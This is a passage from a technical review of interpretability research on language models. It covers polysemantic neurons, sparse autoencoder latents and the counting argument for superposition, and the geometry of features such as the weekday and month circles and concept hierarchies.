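| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as BERT's own units. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets.

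In both studies led by Wes Gurnee, real neurons did better than random mixtures. The BERT experiment does not contradict this, because its units are coordinates of the model's final output, not neurons, and without a privileged basis there is no reason to expect them to stand out from random directions. The experiment is still a reason to treat a coherent set of top examples as weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning, or that it is a natural unit at all.

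### Describing neurons by their parts

Recent methods try to list the several meanings a neuron can have. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically with language models. One model writes a broad explanation of the text that strongly activates a neuron. Another breaks the explanation into simple conditions, and a clustering step merges those that mean nearly the same thing. A third model rewrites each explanation several times so that it better predicts how strongly the neuron responds to new text.

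They applied the method to neurons from four layers in each of three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5. The rewritten explanations predicted activations moderately well, with scores between 0.39 and 0.66.

These averages are rough. The method uses only text that activates a neuron strongly, so it misses meanings that produce weak responses. It could also count one meaning twice if the clustering step fails to merge two descriptions of it. As the experiment on BERT suggests, a useful check would be to run the same procedure on random directions and count the meanings it finds.

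Researchers can also read a neuron's meanings from its weights, which avoids having to choose a dataset. Each neuron in a language model has weight vectors that determine what it responds to and what it adds to the model's activations. Comparing one of these vectors with the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary gives one number per word. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, noticed that these numbers have high kurtosis for neurons with a single clear meaning, with most near zero and a few very large. Other researchers had linked a set of neurons in Llama-2-7B to specific concepts, and the median neuron in that set had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons.

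Their method, called ROTATE, looks for directions with high kurtosis close to a neuron's weight vector w. It searches for a vector v that maximizes

λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + cos(v, w),

where cos(v, w) is the cosine similarity, which keeps v close to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method then hides the words that contributed most to the kurtosis and searches again, 50 times in all. Each result is called a vocabulary channel.

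Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each of a neuron's channels, then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. On average, 58 to 71 percent passed in Llama and 46 to 47 percent in Gemma, compared with 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline. Features from sparse autoencoders reached 33 to 49 percent, but the researchers had to adapt these autoencoders, which were trained to reconstruct activations, to split weights.

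Removing a channel from a neuron's weights selectively reduced the neuron's response to the matching inputs, which suggests that the channel helps produce that response. The researchers fixed the number of channels in advance, so it does not show how many meanings a neuron has. The method can also find only meanings that show up as groups of words in the vocabulary.

These results only slightly weaken the view that neurons are poor units of analysis. They show that a neuron which looks incoherent under one label may be understandable as a collection of parts, but the explanation then comes from the parts rather than the whole neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues concluded from the small share of universal neurons that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does, and nothing in the newer work contradicts this. A few neurons, such as the curve detectors and the context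 neurons, are good units by themselves.

### Why neurons share features

Trained networks contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as the toy models suggested they would, although nobody can rule out that the monosemantic ones have very rare second meanings.

Explaining why neurons share features is much harder. InceptionV1 has a neuron just for cars before it mixes cars with dogs. Olah and colleagues inferred from this that the mixing is in some sense deliberate, but accidental sharing, which occurs in small networks with neurons to spare, could produce the same sequence.

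Comparing training runs also doesn't show whether features share neurons by accident or because of a shortage of neurons. Few neurons recurred across training runs of GPT-2, as one would expect if the sharing were accidental. But a shortage could have the same result if there are many equally good ways to share neurons.

Dreyer and colleagues found that neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-34 appeared less polysemantic than those in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, even though the layer has only 512 neurons, a quarter as many. This seems to count against the view that neurons are polysemantic because a layer has too few of them. If all three networks had to represent the same features, the neurons in the narrower layer should have been more polysemantic. But the deeper networks may represent more features, and the researchers leave the comparison between architectures to future work.

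The evidence from single neurons does not include a count of the features in a layer. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues argue that the number must be very large, because GPT-3 probably has information about more people than its roughly five million neurons, and people are only one kind of thing that a language model has to recognize. This is plausible, but it estimates what the whole model knows rather than the number of directions in any one layer. Some of that knowledge may not need a feature for each person, and the rest is spread over many layers. Inspecting neurons cannot supply the count, because the features that matter most for it have no neuron of their own.

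## Features recovered from trained language models

A sparse autoencoder searches for features in every direction of a layer, not just along its neurons. It also gives a count of features to compare with the layer's width, so researchers often cite its results as evidence that language models use superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run text through a finished language model and record the activations h of one layer. They then train a separate small network to rebuild h:

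a = ReLU(E(h − c) + b), ĥ = Da + c.

Each entry of a is called a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. The name keeps latents apart from features, because whether latents are features is the point in dispute. Training minimizes

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ.

The first term favors an accurate copy. The second penalizes every active latent, so that only a few respond to any input. The columns of D have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents. In both designs, researchers choose the total number of latents in advance.

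Recovering features resembles compressed sensing, except that the feature directions are also unknown. Stronger methods than autoencoders exist, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, worried that these might recover features that the model itself cannot use. An autoencoder is built much like a layer of the model, so its ability to extract features should be similar to the model's.

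### Seven latents for every neuron

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096. In that autoencoder, 168 latents never activated in 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one example in a million. The remaining 3,636 latents amount to about seven per neuron.

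One latent responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. No neuron responds in the same way, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding the latent at its maximum made the model generate text in Arabic script.

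The researchers picked this example because it is easy to check. For a fairer sample, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated how interpretable 162 latents and neurons were, without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, to avoid judging a neuron only by its top examples. On a scale up to 14, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so he could not guess what the typical neuron represented. Latents also scored higher in an automated test, in which the language model Claude used a description of each latent or neuron to pick out the tokens it makes more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

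The latents also recurred in a second model trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They studied activations from the middle of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents, but 65 percent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token.

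The latents covered people, countries, chemical elements and abstract ideas such as inner conflict. Many responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The latents mostly did not correspond to single neurons. In a random sample from a smaller autoencoder, 82 percent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

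Templeton and colleagues tested some latents by steering, which means fixing a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. When they set the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent responds to many kinds of programming error, from misspelled variables to division by zero. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it far below zero made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. When they raised a third latent, which responds to functions that add numbers, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

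### The counting argument

Anthropic did not publish the width of Claude 3 Sonnet. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives 768 to 8,192 dimensions as typical for language models. Even at 8,192, there would be about 1,500 responding latents for each dimension. Guha calls results of this kind "direct empirical evidence for superposition". The conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The directions come from the network's activations and are not products of the autoencoder.
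2. Each latent stands for a distinct feature.
3. The network uses these features.
4. There are more of them than the layer has dimensions.

In the one-layer model, the count would still exceed 512 if only one latent in seven met the first three conditions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than one in a thousand would be enough. An objection therefore has to apply to nearly all the latents or show that the counting method is wrong.

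### Latents from untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that, in many settings, autoencoder latents from trained Pythia models and from versions with random weights had similar interpretability scores, especially in the larger models. This is unexpected if the latents reflect what a model has learned, because an autoencoder should then find much less in a model that has learned nothing. A language model described each latent, and the score measured how well the description identified the tokens that activated it. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where a word had no consistent embedding from one occurrence to the next.

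A latent that responds to a single word can get a good score because it is easy to describe, and such latents can appear even in a model with random weights, which still gives different words different activations. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also clearer in small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many single-word latents and some that responded to odd mixtures of contexts, which they could make little sense of.

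These differences answer the objection for abstract latents, such as the one for programming errors, but not for a bare count of latents, which includes the simple ones too. Heap and colleagues also suggest that language may have a sparse structure that a random network preserves. An autoencoder could then correctly describe an untrained model's activations, but its latents would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned.

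### Finding the right directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic activations with known features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, four designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders recovered the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another design closely matched only three of the 3,200.

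Superposition was built into the data, so the failures concern which directions the autoencoders found, not whether superposition was present. Even a 7 percent recovery rate means that 224 of the 3,200 true features were found, more than twice the number of dimensions. But over 90 percent of the true features had no matching latent, even though the number of latents was correct and the reconstruction seemed reasonably good.

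An autoencoder can reconstruct its input more accurately while recovering fewer of the true features. Bal trained TopK autoencoders on a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. When 13 latents could be active at a time, the reconstruction error was about 0.0003, and the autoencoder recovered 11 percent of the features. When only four could be active, the error was over 30 times larger, but the autoencoder recovered all the features. Extra active latents make reconstruction easier, so training puts less pressure on the autoencoder to find the few directions that produced the data.

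On real activations nobody can check the directions against an answer key. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built autoencoders that could not learn freely. In one version, each latent's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with the following scores:

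| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions held near random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting named concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The intervention result in the last row matters most, because interventions are supposed to be stronger evidence than descriptions.

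The restriction still leaves room for learning, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, but turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises this to about 0.6. Training could also freely adjust the encoder, which determines when each latent responds. The experiment still shows that a latent can point well away from a feature and do about as well on these tests, so a good score is weak evidence for the latent's exact direction. But it doesn't show that trained latents are as arbitrary as random directions.

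### One feature, many latents

Larger autoencoders often divide one latent into several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. In an autoencoder with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, there were three base64 latents: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. In a still larger autoencoder, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. In autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco became two and then eleven as the number of latents grew from one million to 34 million.

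Splitting can produce more latents than the layer has dimensions, even without superposition. Suppose that a layer has 200 dimensions and represents 100 words and 100 topics, each in its own perpendicular direction. When "the" appears in a physics text, the features for "the" and for physics are both active at strength 1. An autoencoder could use one latent for each, with a penalty of 2λ, or a single latent for "the in physics", pointing halfway between the two directions at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favours the single latent. An autoencoder with enough latents would learn one for each of the 10,000 combinations, or 50 per dimension, and all of them would be easy to interpret.

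Even the numbers for Claude 3 Sonnet could in principle arise this way. Pairing 3,500 features with another 3,500 gives about 12 million combinations, and the 7,000 original features would fit into 8,192 dimensions without any overlap. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a large feature count alone cannot settle whether the model uses superposition.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their sparsity penalty may favour features for combinations, such as "the" in physics texts, but they think the model itself represents some of these combinations. If the model had only separate features for "the" and "physics", its prediction would be the sum of what usually follows "the" and what usually appears in physics texts. A feature for the combination allows a sharper prediction. In their model, the latent for "the" in machine learning made words such as "dataset" and "classifier" more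 likely, while a latent for abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

Not all the additional latents are pieces of old ones. Templeton and colleagues found latents about earthquakes in their two larger autoencoders that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. The latents for individual people and chemical elements also don't look like a word paired with a topic. But such latents may combine other features in a less obvious way. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model with features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would not need a separate one for New York City.

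A less interesting form of duplication also inflates the list. Neel Nanda repeated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. But more than half of the latents were very rarely active, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. One input activated 95 percent of these rare latents. Bricken and colleagues had left out their own rarest latents, which they consider a product of autoencoder training.

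Automatic descriptions of latents can also be misleading. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined latents that predicted a property of a text well and found that some had wrong descriptions and others seemed unrelated to the property's meaning.

Bricken and colleagues doubt that a layer has one correct number of features. A small autoencoder may find broad features that a larger one splits into more specific ones. Autoencoders are therefore useful at any size, but uncertainty about the number of features weakens an argument that depends on comparing that number with the width of the layer.

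### Whether the network uses the directions

An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what later layers do with them, so if changing a latent has the effect its label predicts, that is new evidence for the label. The steering experiments provide this evidence for individual latents. Very large changes can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, so removing a latent where it is naturally active is a less disruptive test. Templeton and colleagues ran this test on the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The two latents that contributed most to the answer "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which became active although the text never mentions it.

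For comparison, they built directions more simply, by subtracting the activations for a few examples without a concept from those for examples with it. They could not interpret these directions, and in most cases steering with them failed even where steering with the latent had worked. This suggests that the latents captured something the subtraction missed, though the comparison covered only a few concepts.

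Steering tests latents one at a time, and nobody has tested millions of them. It also shows only that a direction affects the output, not that the direction is a separate feature. In the example of words and topics, pushing the activations towards the direction for "the" in physics text would make physics words more likely, even though the model has no feature for that combination.

Removing a latent can also give a false negative. In Bal's toy model, a feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. Bal then removed each matched latent to see whether the output changed. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched latents had no effect. In a well-trained one, two had no effect. Some of the latents that had no effect matched their features almost perfectly, at 0.9998.

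These latents had no effect because they were never active when the feature was present. One cause was poor training. In the poorly trained autoencoder, other latents often took their place among the few that TopK keeps. The other cause was superposition. Two features that form an opposite pair lie on one line, so a single latent matches both when the sign is ignored, but because of its ReLU it can respond to only one of them. In five such pairs, the latent could not detect the other feature, yet shifting activations along the same line strongly changed that feature's output.

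The toy model used all 22 features, so the audit shows a fault in how researchers match latents to features. It isn't evidence that networks ignore features they store. A latent can closely match a feature's direction without detecting that feature, and removing the latent can have no effect even when the model uses the feature. Bal also applied the audit to a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only seven of 83 concepts had a matching latent, and removing one of those seven latents had no effect. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which is hard to reconcile with each feature having its own latent.

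### What the reconstruction leaves out

No autoencoder copies the activations perfectly. The autoencoders trained by Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Bricken and colleagues found that replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's copy increased the model's prediction error by 21 percent as much as deleting the layer did. With 131,072 latents, that figure fell to 5.5 percent.

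Some of the error probably consists of features that the autoencoder missed. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had latents for only about 60 percent of them. Concepts that appeared more often in text were more likely to have their own latent, and the chance passed one half when a concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of responding latents. An autoencoder would therefore need about a billion responding latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues think their list of features is probably orders of magnitude too short.

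If part of the error comes from missing features, the true count is higher, which doesn't weaken the counting argument. But part of the error could also come from things that no list of separate directions describes well, such as curved or multi-dimensional features. The total error doesn't show how much comes from each.

### The dispute over what the counts mean

Split latents, such as those for base64, point in similar directions. This contradicts Guha's argument that millions of features in a space with far fewer dimensions must be nearly perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues also found related directions bunched together, though they had expected them to be evenly spread, as in toy models. The results still made them more confident that some version of superposition is true. Templeton and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the theory "still isn't that tested".

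Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research. They write that polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. The example of words and topics is one such case. Their position is the better reading of the counts alone. The interventions make it hard to dismiss the latents as artifacts of the autoencoder, but no experiment has yet shown that a single layer of a language model uses more latents than it has dimensions and that those latents are not combinations of a smaller set.

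*The Signs Were Always There*, from researchers at Amazon Web Services, raises a different objection, arguing that single coordinates of the residual stream can be read directly and carry almost no shared information, unlike the coupled dimensions of toy models. If so, researchers don't need to search for hidden directions. The paper's method uses only the sign of each coordinate. To find a concept such as animals, the researchers run 50 example words through a model one at a time and keep the coordinates whose signs best separate these words from the rest of the vocabulary. For 175 concepts in four language models, the share of matching signs identified the concept's words almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced every number in the final activations with 1 or −1, the models kept 56 to 94 percent of their top-five accuracy in predicting the next token.

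These findings are stronger evidence against the need for an autoencoder than against superposition. A pattern of signs across many coordinates is a direction. The method found between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts per model, far more than there are coordinates, so each coordinate must help represent many concepts. Suppressing a concept required flipping the signs of more than about 200 to 500 coordinates, so no single coordinate controlled it. The list of concepts also has the same weakness as a list of latents, because many of its concepts could be combinations of others.

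Uncorrelated coordinates are not evidence against superposition either. In the large toy networks described earlier, the feature directions come close to a tight frame. If the features are independent and equally variable, a tight frame leaves the coordinates uncorrelated. The features still overlap and interfere with each other, but comparing pairs of coordinates would not reveal this.

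## The arrangement of features in trained language models

Every latent of a sparse autoencoder has a direction, so researchers can search language models for the pairs, triangles and pentagons seen in the toy models. They have found plenty of structure, but most of it links related concepts, such as the months or the names of animals. The shapes in the toy models formed even among unrelated features.

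### Circles of days and months

Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, and the months in another. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles by grouping the latents of sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty works against representing a planar feature with two latents that are always active together, so they expected an autoencoder to learn many latents within the plane, some pointing in similar directions. They therefore sorted the GPT-2 latents into 1,000 groups by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Three of the groups gave circles of days, months and twentieth-century years. Mistral 7B also had circles of days and months.

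The researchers then tested whether some rotation would split each plane into two simpler features. These features might be independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like breeds of dog. The three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among the 1,000 groups for resisting both kinds of split. But this test depends only on where the activations lie, so seven separate features at the same seven points would get the same score.

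Interventions gave stronger evidence. Engels and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers found a plane in which the starting days lay on a circle, moved the activation to the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

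The plane found with the autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and 2.58 with the fitted plane.

### Three explanations of a circle

The toy models suggest that unrelated features repel each other. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which a model could store in the same dimensions because they almost never come up together. A shape that arises this way does not reflect what the features mean.

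A second explanation is that the features are correlated. In the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia passages, the months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passage. A linear decoder recovered the month words from that autoencoder with an R² of 0.98, so interference between them mostly helped.

In the third explanation, the circle is one feature that spans two dimensions, and the months are its values. Prieto and colleagues use the term "value-coding feature" for a number that a linear probe can read from the activations. Representing a position in the year takes two such numbers, a sine and a cosine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

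To show that this can happen without correlation, they trained a small network to output the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated. Linear probes nevertheless recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 22 percent when the researchers removed the coordinate directions, but only to 93 percent when they removed everything else.

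The three explanations make different predictions about the months:

| Explanation | Order around the circle | Effect of changing which months appear together in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Repulsion between unrelated features | Arbitrary | No reason for a calendar order before or after |
| Correlation between features | Follows co-occurrence | The order changes |
| One feature with several dimensions | Follows the calendar | The order stays, if the model still needs the calendar |

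The calendar order of the months is strong evidence that repulsion is not the whole explanation. Twelve months can be arranged around a circle in 11!/2, or about 20 million, ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, and repulsion does not favor calendar order over the others.

It is harder to tell whether correlation or a two-dimensional feature explains the circle, because how often months co-occur also follows the calendar. An experiment could separate the two explanations by swapping month names in passages where the date doesn't matter and leaving passages that require counting months unchanged. If the circle then followed the new pattern of co-occurrence, correlation would be the better explanation.

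The evidence so far suggests that correlation can create a circle and that a model can then compute with it. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so it seems to have formed the circles for some reason other than this kind of arithmetic. The interventions on Mistral and Llama show that changing the position on the circle can change an answer, but they don't show why the circle formed.

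There is some dispute even about whether models use the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues in which Llama represents cyclic concepts in a circle but uses base-10 addition to answer questions about them.

### Nothing between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle of days represented time continuously, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

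Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the model has seven separate states. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the activation along it in equal steps. In layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The change was smoother in layer 28, but that layer is so close to the output that its activations affect the predicted words almost directly.

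They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between weekdays. For sentences that gave a day and a clock time, 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. The time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by about a minute, but a move of the same size outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

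Prompts expressing uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days. In excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, seven clusters remained.

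These results weaken the case that the circle is continuous, but a two-dimensional feature could still have only seven values. Weekdays are naturally discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. Part of the step-like response came from the output scores of the weekday names, although some of it remained when the researchers excluded those scores.

### Categories and hierarchies

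In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived the geometry of concept vectors from the effects those vectors should have on a model's output. Adding the vector for "animal" to a model's final activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. They proved that the "animal" vector must then be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors. Similarly, subtracting the "animal" vector from the "mammal" vector should leave a vector perpendicular to "animal". The vectors for the members of a category should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

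They tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. Each word has a vector that the model uses to score it as the next token. The researchers first whitened these vectors, which means applying a linear transformation that makes their coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance. They then estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and checked it on the others. The concept vectors mostly separated the held-out words from random ones, but not when the researchers shuffled the word vectors among the words. The predicted right angles also appeared.

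The LessWrong forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected that the same shapes appear where they should mean nothing. It reported similar right angles and simplices for categories made of random words, and for animal categories in a model with random, untrained word vectors.

Suppose, for example, that whitening makes the vectors for "sandwich", "France" and "running" perpendicular, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Under the definition used by Park and colleagues, a made-up category containing these words has their average as its vector, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from "sandwich" leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to the category's vector. The post adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, so the difference is not perpendicular there. Gemma's 256,000 token vectors can't all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, but most pairs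 can be nearly perpendicular.

In a reply to the post, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described new ones. When the researchers paired concepts with random parents, the right angles disappeared, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain them. The right angles remained when the researchers shuffled the word vectors but kept every child category inside its parent, as in the example above. But when they estimated parent and child from different words, only the real vectors kept the right angles. The hierarchy therefore does affect the geometry, although the first tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes this kind of geometry to correlation.

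The simplices remain weak evidence. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in one plane form a tetrahedron. Even a regular triangle can form without superposition. In the example, subtracting the average from the three words' vectors leaves vectors exactly 120 degrees apart, like the triangle in the toy models, but there are three dimensions for the three words, so they don't have to share any.

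The closest match to the polyhedra in toy models comes from *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which reports that three related languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B. These shapes are roughly perpendicular to the direction for the language family, and they aren't fully regular because more similar languages are closer together. They too may not result from superposition, since training a network to distinguish categories can push the categories' representations towards the corners of a simplex without any shortage of dimensions. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes this effect, called neural collapse, and its extension to language models.

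### Clusters among latents

Latents that are active in the same documents tend to lie near each other, even though repulsion would spread features apart. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which latents were active within the same 256 tokens. They divided the latents into groups using only these records, then checked whether the groups pointed in different directions. With two groups, one was mostly for code and mathematics and the other for English text. With three, the English latents split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

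The match between co-occurrence and direction was 954 standard deviations above chance on one test and 74 on another. With so many latents, even a modest relationship can be that significant. Feature splitting could also contribute to the match, since latents that divide up one feature point in similar directions and may be active in the same documents. The random baselines don't rule this out. The result fits the correlation explanation better than the repulsion explanation, but it describes the autoencoder's directions, which may not all be the model's own.

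On the largest scale, the directions were spread unevenly through the space. In a tight frame, which many toy models form, the spread would be about the same along every axis. Li and colleagues found that the variance along successive principal axes followed a power law with a slope of −0.47 in layer 12, compared with about −0.25 in layers 0 and 24. At these slopes, the hundredth axis has about a ninth of the first axis's variance in layer 12 and about a third in the other two.

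At the smallest scale, "The Geometry of Concepts" looked for parallelograms, in which the step from Austria to Vienna equals the step from Switzerland to Bern. It found mostly noise among the latents. In the model's early activations, the parallelograms became much clearer after irrelevant directions were removed, including one that mainly tracked word length. But these directions were chosen using the known groups of word pairs, so some improvement was expected.

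Li and colleagues did not explain why any of these structures form.

### A curve for counting characters

The clearest case of one feature that spans several dimensions comes from predicting when a line will end in text with a fixed line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, twist this curve to estimate how much room is left.

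Because the character counts lie on a curve, a linear reading of them can be highest at 40 characters and lower at both 20 and 60, so a single neuron can respond to one range of counts. If the counts lay on a straight line, the reading could only rise or only fall as the count grew.

Correlation between features that are active together can't explain this curve, because each position in the text has only one character count. Repulsion between unrelated features doesn't explain why neighbouring counts are close together. An autoencoder divides the curve among several latents, each covering a range of counts. Counting those latents as separate features would give more features than dimensions, even though the model represents only one quantity.

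The curve also differs from a simple textbook shape. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared the representation of character counts in layer 5 of a language model with an ideal helix, which explained only 18 percent of the variance for counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix's three directions had little effect on line breaking at some widths but caused larger errors as the lines got longer.

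### Overlap in random directions

When a layer has far more features than dimensions, nearly minimal overlap between the features doesn't show that training arranged them, because random directions overlap almost as little. For 10,000 directions of length 1 in 100 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared overlap is 0.0099, the square of the Welch bound. Random directions average 0.0100, which is one divided by the number of dimensions.

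Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, make this comparison exact for features that linear probes read. They give each feature the probe that picks up the least interference, then divide the average squared interference by the lowest value possible for any n directions in m dimensions. The resulting ratio is

m/(n(n − m)) × (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − n), where hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ.

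The number hᵢ is called the leverage of feature i. It also sets an upper limit on the dimensionality D in the proof by Ivanov and colleagues. The leverages add up to m, and the ratio is 1 exactly when they are all equal. For example, if four features in two dimensions each have a leverage of 0.5, the ratio is 1. If one has 0.8 and the others have 0.4 each, it is 1.19.

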